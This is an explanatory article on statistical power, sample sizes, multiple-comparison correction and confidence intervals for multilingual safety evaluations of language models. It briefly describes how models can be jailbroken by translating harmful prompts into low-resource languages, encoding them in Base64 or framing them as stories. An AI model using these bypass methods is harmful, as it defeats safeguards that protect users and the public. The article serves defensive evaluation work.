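# Statistical power and multiple comparisons in safety evaluations with many conditions

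## What a many-condition safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation tests how a language model responds to requests it should refuse, such as a request for help with fraud or a weapon. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but rarely in languages other than English, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. A model may therefore refuse a request in English but answer it in another language. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, describes how Yong and colleagues had earlier got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating prompts into languages with little training data. To find such weaknesses, evaluators give a model the same harmful requests in many forms and compare how often it refuses.

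A many-condition safety evaluation runs each prompt under each condition. A condition is a way of presenting the prompts, such as a language, an encoding (such as Base64) or a framing (such as placing the request inside a story). The model gives one response to each prompt under each condition, and a judge, either a person or another model, labels it. Evaluators compare the other conditions with a baseline condition, usually plain English.

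A hypothetical evaluation has an English plain-text baseline and 40 shifted conditions (30 languages, 5 encodings and 5 framings). The baseline and each shifted condition use the same 100 harmful prompts, so the grid has 4,100 cells. The refusal rate is the share of prompts in a condition that the model refuses, and the failure rate is the remaining share. In the baseline, these are 95% and 5%. The gap is the baseline's refusal rate minus a condition's, in percentage points. If the model refuses 89 of the 100 prompts in Swahili, the Swahili gap is 6 points. A negative gap would mean that the model refuses more often in Swahili than in English.

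Six more failures out of 100 could mean that the model's safeguards are weaker in Swahili. They could also be luck.

### Refusal and harm are different outcomes

A failure in this sense is a non-refusal, which need not be harmful. *Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of how safety carries over between languages, used a judging model to assess separately whether the assistant had refused and whether its response was harmful. Any combination is possible. OpenAI, describing its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, reported progress in "safely completing unsafe requests", meaning engaging with a request without giving dangerous help. A model can also refuse and still produce something harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a case in which the model declined to name an injection dose and then gave specific details of how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's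 grading, which was deliberately conservative, flagged many replies that gave this kind of procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use.

The refusal rate and the rate of unsafe answers therefore need not add up to 100%. If 3 of the 95 baseline refusals are followed by harmful detail, and 4 of the 5 remaining replies are harmful, the refusal rate is 95% and the unsafe rate is 7%.

Refusal and unsafe compliance rates also need not move together across languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B refused adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak 41.1 points more often in Bengali than in English. The replies that did not refuse were also less harmful outside English, scoring 55 on a 100-point harm scale against 73 in English. The study attributes this to the model following long role-play framings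 less competently in other languages, not to better safeguards. A limit on reply length also cut off more of the non-English answers, which lowers harm scores but barely affects refusal rates, since a model usually refuses in its first sentences. For reasons like these, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used refusal as its primary outcome and reported unsafe compliance separately.

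### Small samples and rare failures

A hundred prompts per condition is a realistic number, mostly because each prompt takes so much human work. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union. They tested two models in ten languages, which required over 6,000 new translations validated by native speakers. Even so, three of the five harm categories had only 100 prompts each. Cantonese got a partial set, and a native speaker had to edit its machine translations heavily because they kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin. People then had to read the responses, and most languages had few annotators.

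Quality checks shrink a sample further. Zhou and colleagues began with 300 harmful behaviours and had 190 left after annotators and automatic filters removed the unsuitable ones. For requests about biological or chemical weapons, Frontier Model Forum points out that graders need subject expertise as well as native fluency, and that the prompts may be too sensitive for an ordinary translation service. In the invented evaluation, somebody must check 3,000 translations and label 4,100 responses. Software can produce the encodings with little effort, but a judge still has to label the responses to them.

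Failures are also rare in a model with good safety training, so most of the cells provide little information about where the model fails. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 in seven languages and found that 94.67% of responses were harmless, a broader category than refusals, for the model alone. With the instructions the model receives in Anthropic's consumer app, 99.53% were harmless. At that failure rate of 0.47%, a set of 100 prompts would produce no failures about 62% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that when 1% of prompts produce harm, an evaluator needs 299 prompts to bring the probability of seeing no harm below 5%.

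Some models fail far more often. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), which covers 23 languages, reports that refusal of harmful prompts averaged 87.9% in languages with plentiful training data and 43.9% in languages with little. A 44-point gap is easy to detect with 100 prompts, but a well-trained model is likely to have gaps of only a few points, which are harder to detect.

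### What the refusal rate estimates

A safety evaluation with 100 harmful requests is meant to measure how the model treats requests of that kind, including the many that nobody wrote down. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions, so the observed refusal rate is an estimate of the rate in that population. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, also distinguishes performance on the fixed set of questions from performance on the larger population of similar ones. It notes that two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population, because a claim about the population has to account for randomness in which questions were drawn.

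This population is partly hypothetical, because evaluators seldom draw prompts at random. They write them, or take them from public lists and discard the ones that translate badly. The usual statistical uncertainty covers chance in the draw but not a lopsided choice of prompts. The population is also specific to the procedure. As Kaur stresses, a harm rate depends on the model, how responses are elicited, and the rule for scoring them, and a stricter judge will find a higher rate in the same model.

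Chance enters in two places, even with a perfect judge. One is the draw of prompts: another 100 requests on the same topics would contain more or fewer that the model is inclined to answer. The other is the sampling of responses. A language model normally picks each next word at random according to its computed probabilities, so the same prompt can get a refusal today and an answer tomorrow. Miller writes the score on prompt $i$ as

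$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

where $s_i$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $x_i$ is the model's long-run refusal probability on that prompt, and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of the single response. For $n$ independently drawn prompts, the variance of the observed refusal rate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

with $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ coming from the draw of prompts and $\sigma_i^2$, the variance of $\epsilon_i$, from the sampling of responses.

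The variance behind a 95% refusal rate can come from the draw of prompts, from response sampling, or from both. If the model always refuses 95% of possible prompts and never refuses the other 5%, all the variance comes from the draw, and rerunning the same 100 prompts gives the same result every time. If the model instead always refuses 90% of prompts and refuses the other 10% half the time, the overall rate is still 95%, but response sampling accounts for slightly more than half of the variance. Rerunning a fixed set of 100 prompts, ten of which the model refuses half the time and the rest always, would usually give refusal rates between 92% and 98%, with no change in the model or the prompts.

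Prompts whose label changes from run to run are common, at least in small open models. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls how random the word choice is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts changed label at least once among "refuse", "partial" and "comply". With the temperature at zero, which should remove the randomness, 5% to 12% still changed. Larsen attributes these changes to small numerical differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the judge. The figures probably overstate how much a simple refusal rate would vary, since a move from "partial" to "comply" doesn't change whether the model refused. Evaluators nonetheless often collect one response per prompt. Vij and colleagues ran the English prompts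 three times and the Japanese prompts twice, judged the runs consistent enough, and based their results on a single run per language.

The grid can also contain less independent evidence than its size suggests. The 4,100 responses in the invented evaluation come from only 100 underlying requests, and if the model tends to answer a request in English, it may well tend to answer it in French too. For this reason, Miller treats all translations of one question as a single cluster.

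### False alarms and missed gaps

Because of this variation, an evaluator can make two kinds of mistake about the Swahili gap. The evaluator can report a gap that does not exist (a false positive), in which case the developer retrains the model on Swahili data unnecessarily and perhaps makes it refuse more innocent questions. The evaluator can also miss a real gap (a false negative), in which case the developer ships a model that Swahili speakers can misuse more easily.

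Evaluators use the p-value to limit false positives. It is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no true gap. For 95 refusals against 89, a simple test that treats the two sets of prompts as unrelated gives a p-value of about 0.12. By the usual convention, evaluators declare a gap only when the p-value falls below 0.05, so the developer would not start retraining on this result. The threshold sets how often false positives occur when there is no true gap. As *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes, a p-value below 0.05 does not establish that a difference is real or large.

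A confidence interval is more useful for deciding what to do next. It is a range computed by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. A simple interval for the Swahili gap runs from about −1.5 to 13.5 points, so the data are compatible with no gap and also with a failure rate more than three times the baseline's. A developer therefore has reason to collect more Swahili prompts before retraining or shipping.

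Power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size if the gap exists, so higher power means fewer false negatives. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest gap that a design detects with a stated power, usually 80%. When planning an evaluation, an evaluator can use both to decide whether it is worth running, as Miller suggests.

The invented evaluation is prone to both false positives and missed gaps. Suppose the model is equally safe in all 41 conditions. Forty independent tests against English at the 5% level will produce two false positives on average, with an 87% chance of at least one. On average, one of the two will make the model look less safe than it is, and the other will show it refusing more often than in English. The tests are not independent, because they share a baseline and a set of prompts. This dependence changes the 87% but not the average of two. Correcting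 for multiple comparisons reduces false positives but makes true gaps harder to detect.

Modest drops in the refusal rate are hard to detect even before correcting for multiple comparisons. With 100 prompts per condition, an unpaired test, which ignores that the conditions share the same prompts, has 80% power only if the refusal rate falls from 95% to about 83%, which more than triples the failure rate. A fall to 90%, which doubles the number of harmful requests that get through, would be significant only about one time in four.

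Published evaluations have the same limits. *Mind the GAP* (2026) studied whether models that refuse in text also refrain from harmful actions when they can use software tools. It had about 252 responses per model in each condition, which gave a minimum detectable effect of 10 to 13 points. That range is optimistic because the responses came from three runs of the same scenarios, and the test treated them as independent. The study could easily detect its large gaps, which were 21 to 57 points, but it would probably have missed a gap of six points.

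## Choosing the number of prompts per condition

Before collecting any data, an evaluator chooses the smallest gap worth detecting, the significance level, and the power, and estimates the baseline refusal rate. A formula then uses these values to calculate the required sample size, which shows whether 100 prompts per condition are enough.

Choosing the gap takes the most judgement, because no statistical rule determines it. A sensible choice is the smallest gap that would change a decision, such as whether to release the model in a country where people speak the language. In the invented evaluation, this might be a fall of 5 points, from 95% to 90%. With the usual significance level of 5% and power of 80%, the evaluation would miss a gap of this size one time in five. If ten of the 40 conditions had such a gap, it would miss two on average. To estimate the baseline rate, the evaluator can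 run the English prompts first, since they need no translation.

### Separate prompts in each condition

When each condition has its own prompts, the number required in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{\delta^2}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two refusal rates and $\delta$ is the gap between them. The $z$ values are cut-offs on the normal curve, 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power. The formula makes the sample large enough for the true gap to equal 2.8 standard errors. A gap of 1.96 standard errors would just reach significance, and the other 0.84 is a margin for bad luck in the sample.

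To compare rates of 95% and 90%, the square of 2.8 is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and $\delta^2$ is 0.0025, which gives about 432 prompts per condition. Raising the power to 90% increases this number to 578.

These figures are for a single comparison. With 40 comparisons, the simplest protection against false positives is Bonferroni's rule, which divides the significance level by 40. This raises the first cut-off from 1.96 to 3.23 and the sample size to about 910 prompts per condition.

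The expected refusal rate matters because labels vary most when refusals and answers are equally common. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) applies the same formula to success rates near 50% and gets about 1,600 runs on each side for a 5-point difference. Detecting a 5-point difference takes fewer prompts when refusal rates are far from 50%, but detecting a doubling of the failure rate takes more prompts for a safer model. Detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 99% to 98% takes about 2,300 prompts per condition. Detecting a doubling of the 0.47% rate of harmful responses that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.1 in its consumer app would take about 5,000.

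### The same prompts in every condition

The invented evaluation uses the same 100 requests throughout, so the evaluator can compare each prompt with its own translation. The paired test for this purpose, McNemar's test, uses only the discordant pairs, meaning the prompts that the model refuses in one condition and not in the other. If $\psi$ is the share of discordant pairs, the number of prompts is approximately

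$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{\psi} + z_\beta\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Medical researchers use this formula when they give two diagnostic tests to the same patients. For example, *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* used it to plan a comparison of two screening tools for malnutrition in cancer patients in Nairobi.

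Suppose the model refuses 7% of prompts only in English and 2% only in Swahili. The gap is 5 points, the discordant share is 9%, and the formula gives about 280 prompts, against 432 without pairing. Dividing the significance level by 40 raises the number of prompts needed with pairing from about 280 to about 590.

Nobody knows the discordant share in advance, but *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives its limits. The share is at least the gap between the two rates, and it is largest when the two results on a prompt are unrelated. For 95% against 90%, the limits are 5% and 14%, which correspond to about 155 and 437 prompts. Pairing can therefore save anywhere from none to nearly two-thirds of the prompts.

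*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) can narrow the range. It measured how often pairs of language models gave the same result on the same test questions, and fitted an equation that predicts agreement from accuracy. For two models with accuracies of 90% and 95%, the equation predicts different results on about 9% of questions. That is only a starting guess here, because the equation was fitted to pairs of models, and this comparison is between two languages in one model.

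Discordant pairs can be much rarer. In two of the comparisons by Zhou and colleagues, the model's refusals differed on only one prompt and on five prompts, with four of the five in one direction. The gaps were 0.5 and 1.6 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero. With five discordant pairs, the exact version of McNemar's test cannot produce a p-value below 0.05, even if all five are in the same direction. That requires at least six pairs, all in the same direction, or eleven if the evaluator divides the significance level by 40.

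An evaluator who is unsure what share of pairs will be discordant can count the discordant pairs partway through the study and add more prompts if there are too few. This is safe as long as nobody looks at which condition has more refusals, since the total number of discordant pairs doesn't show whether the refusal rates differ.

### What a given number of prompts can detect

When the budget fixes the number of prompts, as it often does, it is more useful to calculate the minimum detectable effect for that sample size. The table gives this effect in percentage points, for a 95% baseline and 80% power. The paired columns assume that the model refuses 2% of prompts only in the shifted condition, regardless of the size of the gap.

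| Prompts per condition | Separate prompts, one test | Separate prompts, corrected for 40 tests | Paired prompts, one test | Paired prompts, corrected for 40 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 18.3 | 34.4 |
| 100 | 12.2 | 19.6 | 10.6 | 19.3 |
| 200 | 7.9 | 12.6 | 6.3 | 11.1 |
| 500 | 4.6 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 5.6 |

With 100 prompts and a correction for 40 tests, the refusal rate has to fall from 95% to about 76% before the evaluation is likely to detect the change. At that point, the failure rate is almost five times the baseline's.

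Pairing helps most with small gaps. A 30-point gap means at least 30% of the pairs are discordant, so pairing has little variation left to remove. At 50 prompts with correction, the paired figure is larger than the unpaired one. Both formulas rely on a normal approximation that is rough with so few prompts, so the first row is only a guide.

The invented evaluation has 3,000 translations. To detect a 5-point gap in each of 30 languages, it would need about 8,400 without correction for multiple comparisons and 17,800 with it.

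### More prompts or more responses per prompt

Collecting several responses to each prompt costs far less than translating new prompts. Whether it helps depends on where the variation comes from. Miller gives a sample-size formula that separates the two sources:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Miller wrote this formula for two models answering the same questions, but it also applies to one model under two conditions, A and B. Each prompt has a long-run refusal probability in each condition, and $\omega^2$ is the variance across prompts of the difference between these two probabilities. $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average variances from response sampling, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of responses per prompt. Extra responses per prompt shrink only the last two terms. With one response per prompt in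 each condition, the formula nearly matches the paired one above, giving 275 prompts instead of 280 for the Swahili example.

In Miller's example, an evaluation has 198 questions, and the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across them. Raising the number of responses per question from 1 to 10 cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. More responses could lower it only to about 6.6 points, because the variation between questions remains. In a second example, with no response sampling noise, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions.

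Refusal probabilities aren't spread evenly in this way. A well-trained model refuses most harmful prompts nearly every time, so the gain from extra responses depends on the few remaining prompts. Suppose the model refuses 10% of the prompts half the time in both languages, refuses another 10% always in English but only half the time in Swahili, and always refuses the rest. The refusal rates are again 95% and 90%. By Miller's formula, the evaluator needs 306 prompts with one response each or 95 with ten, so the 100 prompts in the invented evaluation would be enough for a single test with ten responses per prompt. If the gap instead came from prompts that the model always refuses in English and never in Swahili, the evaluator would learn no more from ten responses per prompt than from one.

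An evaluator can't tell from an average refusal rate which of these situations holds. NIST gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. On the table problems, results varied less within a single question and more between questions. To learn how much refusals vary within and between prompts, an evaluator needs several responses per prompt from a pilot or an earlier evaluation.

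Cost decides the rest. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows, for a related estimate, that when responses are the only cost and new prompts are free, one response to each of as many prompts as possible gives the lowest variance. Translated prompts are far from free. If preparing a prompt costs $c_p$ and collecting and judging a pair of responses costs $c_r$, Miller's formula implies that the best number of responses per prompt is about

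$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_r}\cdot\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{\omega^2}}$$

In the example with the wavering prompts, the second ratio is about 3.3. The best number is about eight if a checked translation costs 20 times as much as a pair of responses, and about two if they cost the same.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared repeating questions with adding new ones on MMLU, a large existing multiple-choice exam. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of model calls for new questions first, then for rewordings once the questions ran out. On a safety benchmark, variation between repeated judgments of the same responses accounted for under 0.5% of the variance. That part of the study didn't repeat the responses themselves, so it doesn't show whether repeated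 responses are worth collecting.

### How many responses a prompt needs

Larsen simulated smaller refusal evaluations of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, by drawing some of the 20 responses to each prompt and checking whether their majority label matched the majority label of all 20. In the version revised in October 2026, a single response matches for 92.5% of prompts, three responses for 95.1%, and ten for 97.8%. When the comparison is with five responses at the same temperature, a single response matches for 98.7% of prompts at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt in general, although one is enough at temperature zero and high temperatures call for more than three.

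This advice is about labelling individual prompts correctly. Estimating a refusal rate is a different problem, because one response per prompt already gives the right rate on average, and the errors partly cancel across prompts. A majority vote can make the estimate worse. If the model answers a harmful request three times in ten, a vote over many responses records a refusal and leaves out the times it answered. An evaluator who collects several responses should average them for each prompt, and should not count ten responses to one prompt as ten independent observations.

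Miller advises against running everything at temperature zero to get this high agreement, unless the model will run at that temperature in use. The change alters the model's behaviour and may only move variation from the responses to the prompts. In one of Miller's examples, the probability of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and lowering the temperature to zero makes every question a certain success or a certain failure. This triples the variance between questions, which extra responses cannot reduce.

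Repeated responses also help measure the risk from a user who keeps asking. Among the prompts that a model answered at least once in Larsen's study, the median number of attempts needed to get an answer was two. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) objects that most studies of repeated prompting report how often labels change without estimating how many harmful answers to expect from realistic numbers of queries. That estimate requires a refusal probability for each prompt, and therefore many responses per prompt.

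### Many thin conditions or a few large ones

With 3,000 translations, an evaluator could test 30 languages with 100 prompts each, ten with 300, or five with 600. If the prompts are paired and the evaluator divides the significance level by the number of languages, the minimum detectable effect is about 19 points with 30 languages, 7 with ten and 4 with five.

Thirty conditions with few prompts each are still the better design if the evaluator fears a collapse in some unchecked language. A gap like the 44 points in the study of 23 languages would be obvious even with 50 prompts per language. This design also works well for questions about a group of conditions, such as whether the model refuses less often in low-resource languages overall, because the evaluator can average over the group. The gain from averaging is limited because translations of the same prompt are not independent, which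 clustered standard errors take into account.

A compromise is to screen every language with 50 prompts and use the other 1,500 translations to test 300 new prompts in each of the five worst. The second stage needs correction for only five tests and can detect a gap of about 6 points. Its prompts must be new because the worst languages in the screen rank there partly by chance. The screen can also miss real gaps. A language with a 5-point gap would average five failures in 50 prompts, and if the other 29 languages had no gap, about three of them would have five or more failures by chance.

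An evaluator who follows up the Swahili result with more prompts should fix the number of new prompts in advance, or use a stopping rule designed for repeated testing. Card and colleagues point out that anyone who keeps adding small batches of prompts, testing after each batch until the p-value drops below 0.05, will eventually get a significant result.

In principle, giving more prompts to the conditions whose results vary more is more efficient than giving every condition the same number. But the evaluator must first estimate those variances, and a pilot of 30 prompts at a 5% failure rate would contain only one or two failures. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that noise from a small pilot can make this kind of allocation less efficient than equal samples.

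The baseline is an exception, because it takes part in all 40 comparisons. If English has too few prompts, an unlucky English sample shifts every gap in the same direction. When the prompts are not paired, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to make the baseline larger than each of the $m$ other conditions by a factor of

$$\sqrt{m\,\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}$$

For 40 shifted conditions at 90% and an English baseline at 95%, the ratio of baseline prompts to prompts per shifted condition is about 4.6. A single test for a 5-point gap then needs about 315 prompts in each shifted condition and 1,450 in English, instead of 432 in every condition. This reduces the total number of prompts by a fifth, and the extra English prompts need no translation.

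In a paired design, extra English prompts without translations add little, but extra English responses to the existing prompts can help. In the example where responses to the same prompt vary, collecting ten responses per prompt in English and one in Swahili reduces the number of prompts needed from 306 to 236. The same English responses can be reused in the other 39 comparisons.

### Simulating the evaluation

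An evaluator can estimate power by simulation, following a procedure from Card and colleagues, when a design combines shared prompts, several responses, unequal samples and a correction for 40 tests. No simple formula covers that combination. The evaluator specifies a process that could generate the data, including the size of the true gap, simulates thousands of datasets from it, and runs the planned test on each one. The estimated power is the share of datasets in which the gap is significant and in the right direction.

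Card and colleagues simulate a comparison of two models that agree on 90% of questions. One model alone is right on 6% and the other alone on 4%, a true difference of 2 points. The power to detect this difference is about 25% with 500 questions and nearly 80% with 2,000. *NLP power analysis* (2020), a set of notebooks they published with the paper, provides code to adapt.

For the invented evaluation, a simulation would give each of the 100 requests its own refusal probability in English, lower some of those probabilities in the languages that have a gap, and draw a response for each request in each language. It could then estimate things that the formulas can't, such as how often the evaluation would find at least three of five weak languages. Running it with no gaps would check whether the planned test keeps false positives to 5%. The assumed refusal probabilities are the weak point, so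 it makes sense to try several sets of them.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python package that calculates power from a two-proportion formula or by simulation. In the simulation, users can set the share of items on which shared difficulty links the two results. Chandrahas calls this setting a simplification and its results indicative.

The choice of test also affects power. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found that the exact and continuity-corrected versions of McNemar's test have considerably less power than the alternatives. evalci uses these two versions, the exact one when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs and the corrected one otherwise. An evaluator who plans with the paired formula above and then analyses the results with evalci's McNemar test will therefore have less power than planned. Estimating power by simulation,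 using the same test as the analysis, avoids this mismatch.

### Why small studies exaggerate the gaps they find

Low power also distorts the gaps that an evaluation finds. With 100 separate prompts per condition and 95 refusals in the baseline, an observed gap has to reach 8 points to be significant. If the true gap is 5 points, the result can be significant only when chance raises the observed gap to at least 8.

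The same normal approximation as before gives the size of the distortion. With 100 prompts and a true gap of 5 points, the significant estimates average 9.5 points, nearly twice the true gap. Correcting for 40 tests lowers the power from 27% to 3% and raises that average to about 13 points. A developer who reads only the significant results would then conclude that the model fails in that language more than three times as often as in English, when it actually fails twice as often.

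Card and colleagues brought this argument to language processing, drawing on work by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin. Gelman and Carlin call the factor by which significant results overstate the true effect a Type M (magnitude) error. A Type S (sign) error is a significant result in the wrong direction. In the 500-question example, significant differences overstate the true difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 questions, the factor is 1.1. *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) gives a more extreme, low-power case in which significant results are about five times too large and 6% of them have the wrong sign.

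In the research that Card and colleagues surveyed, 69% of comparisons based on human ratings at a major 2019 conference used 100 items or fewer. Larger samples could also be inadequate when the differences were small. One standard test with 1,821 sentences could detect an improvement of about 1 point, but the improvements papers claimed on it averaged 0.57 points.

Exaggerated estimates can make later studies too small. An evaluator who plans a replication to detect a published 10-point gap will choose too few prompts if the true gap is 5 points. Planning for the smallest gap that matters is safer, whatever earlier studies found.

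For the same reason, it is a mistake to calculate power after the evaluation from the gap it observed. This "observed power" is only the p-value in another form. A p-value of exactly 0.05 gives an observed power of about 50%, and a larger p-value always gives a lower one. The 6-point Swahili gap had a p-value of 0.12, so its observed power is about 35%. This low figure is not further evidence that the gap is real and the test was too weak to detect it. An evaluator can avoid the circularity by calculating power for a gap chosen on other grounds, and can report, for example, that 100 prompts had about a 27% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. That figure does not depend on the Swahili responses.

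## Computing an interval for one condition's refusal rate

Once a judge has labelled the responses, the evaluator can calculate a confidence interval for each condition's refusal rate. The usual methods treat the 100 labels in a condition as independent draws with the same probability of refusal. This is reasonable with one response per prompt. If the evaluator counts repeated responses to a prompt separately, or if many prompts are close variants, the interval will usually be too narrow.

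### The textbook interval

The interval in most textbooks is the observed refusal rate $\hat p$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller recommends this formula for evaluations of language models. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal curve. With 90 refusals in 100 prompts, the standard error is 3 percentage points and the interval runs from 84.1% to 95.9%.

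The formula gives misleading intervals when the refusal rate is near 0% or 100%. With 98 refusals it gives 95.3% to 100.7%, which includes impossible rates. With 100 refusals the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 100 prompts can't prove that the model never fails.

Both problems appear in Anthropic's September 2026 system card. Claude Mythos 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.67% of 300 harmful prompts about elections. The card gives a margin of 0.66 points, which puts the upper limit at 100.33%. It gives no margin for models that scored 100%. The Wilson interval, explained below, runs from 98.7% to 100% for a perfect score on 300 prompts, so such a model could still fail on more than 1% of requests.

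An evaluator can cut off the part of the interval above 100%. The more serious problem is that the lower limit is too high. A model that refuses 94% of harmful prompts in the long run will refuse at least 98 out of 100 about 6% of the time. That is not especially rare, but the textbook interval for 98 refusals excludes 94%.

For a model with a true refusal rate of 95%, the textbook interval from 100 prompts contains the true rate only about 88% of the time. For a true rate of 99%, that drops to about 63%, mostly because 37% of such evaluations have no failures, which gives an interval of zero width at 100%.

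The bootstrap can also produce an interval of zero width. It draws thousands of new samples of 100 labels from the observed labels, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting refusal rates as the interval. If every observed label is a refusal, every new sample has a 100% refusal rate, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. For this reason, *SomaliBench Eval* switches to Wilson intervals for perfect scores.

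### Three alternatives

The Wilson interval uses the same normal approximation but calculates the standard error differently. The textbook method uses the observed rate in the standard error. Wilson's method takes each possible true rate $p$, calculates the standard error that $p$ would produce, and keeps $p$ if the observed rate is within 1.96 of those standard errors. For $k$ refusals in $n$ prompts, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, this gives

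$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

If the model refuses every prompt, the lower limit of the Wilson interval is $n/(n+z^2)$. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of refusals on biological research prompts, uses Wilson intervals because textbook intervals contain the true rate far too rarely near 0% and 100%, where many of its results lie. Zhou and colleagues also use Wilson intervals. For a model with no unsafe answers to 190 prompts, they report an unsafe rate of 0.0%, with an interval from 0.0% to 2.0%.

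The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the normal approximation and uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the refusal rate at which $k$ or more refusals would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would. If $B_q(a,b)$ is the value below which a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ has probability $q$, the interval is

$$\left[\,B_{0.025}(k,\;n-k+1),\;\; B_{0.975}(k+1,\;n-k)\,\right]$$

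with the lower limit set to 0% if there are no refusals and the upper limit set to 100% if there are no failures.

The Beta-posterior interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about the refusal rate before seeing the data. With a uniform prior, which treats all refusal rates as equally likely, the distribution after $k$ refusals in $n$ prompts is a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$. The interval leaves out 2.5% at each end:

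$$\left[\,B_{0.025}(k+1,\;n-k+1),\;\; B_{0.975}(k+1,\;n-k+1)\,\right]$$

Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this interval. A confidence interval doesn't support that statement, although people often read it that way.

The table gives the 95% intervals, in per cent, for three results on 100 prompts.

| Method | 100 refusals | 98 refusals | 90 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
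| Textbook | 100 to 100 | 95.3 to 100.7 | 84.1 to 95.9 |
| Bootstrap | 100 to 100 | 95 to 100 | 84 to 95 |
| Wilson | 96.3 to 100 | 93.0 to 99.4 | 82.6 to 94.5 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 96.4 to 100 | 93.0 to 99.8 | 82.4 to 95.1 |
| Beta posterior | 96.4 to 99.97 | 93.0 to 99.4 | 82.5 to 94.4 |

The last three methods nearly agree, and for 98 refusals they give a lower limit more than 2 points below the textbook one. The upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 7% with these methods, compared with 4.7% with the textbook interval.

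In the invented evaluation, the Wilson interval is 88.8% to 97.8% for the 95 English refusals and 81.4% to 93.7% for the 89 Swahili ones. The overlap does not show that there is no gap, because intervals can overlap even when a test finds a significant difference. With 95 refusals against 86, for example, the intervals would still overlap, but an ordinary unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.03.

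### How the methods perform in simulations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations, where the true rate is known. (CLT stands for central limit theorem.) They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 100%, and for each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated this 80,000-dataset simulation five times, then counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate, for confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%.

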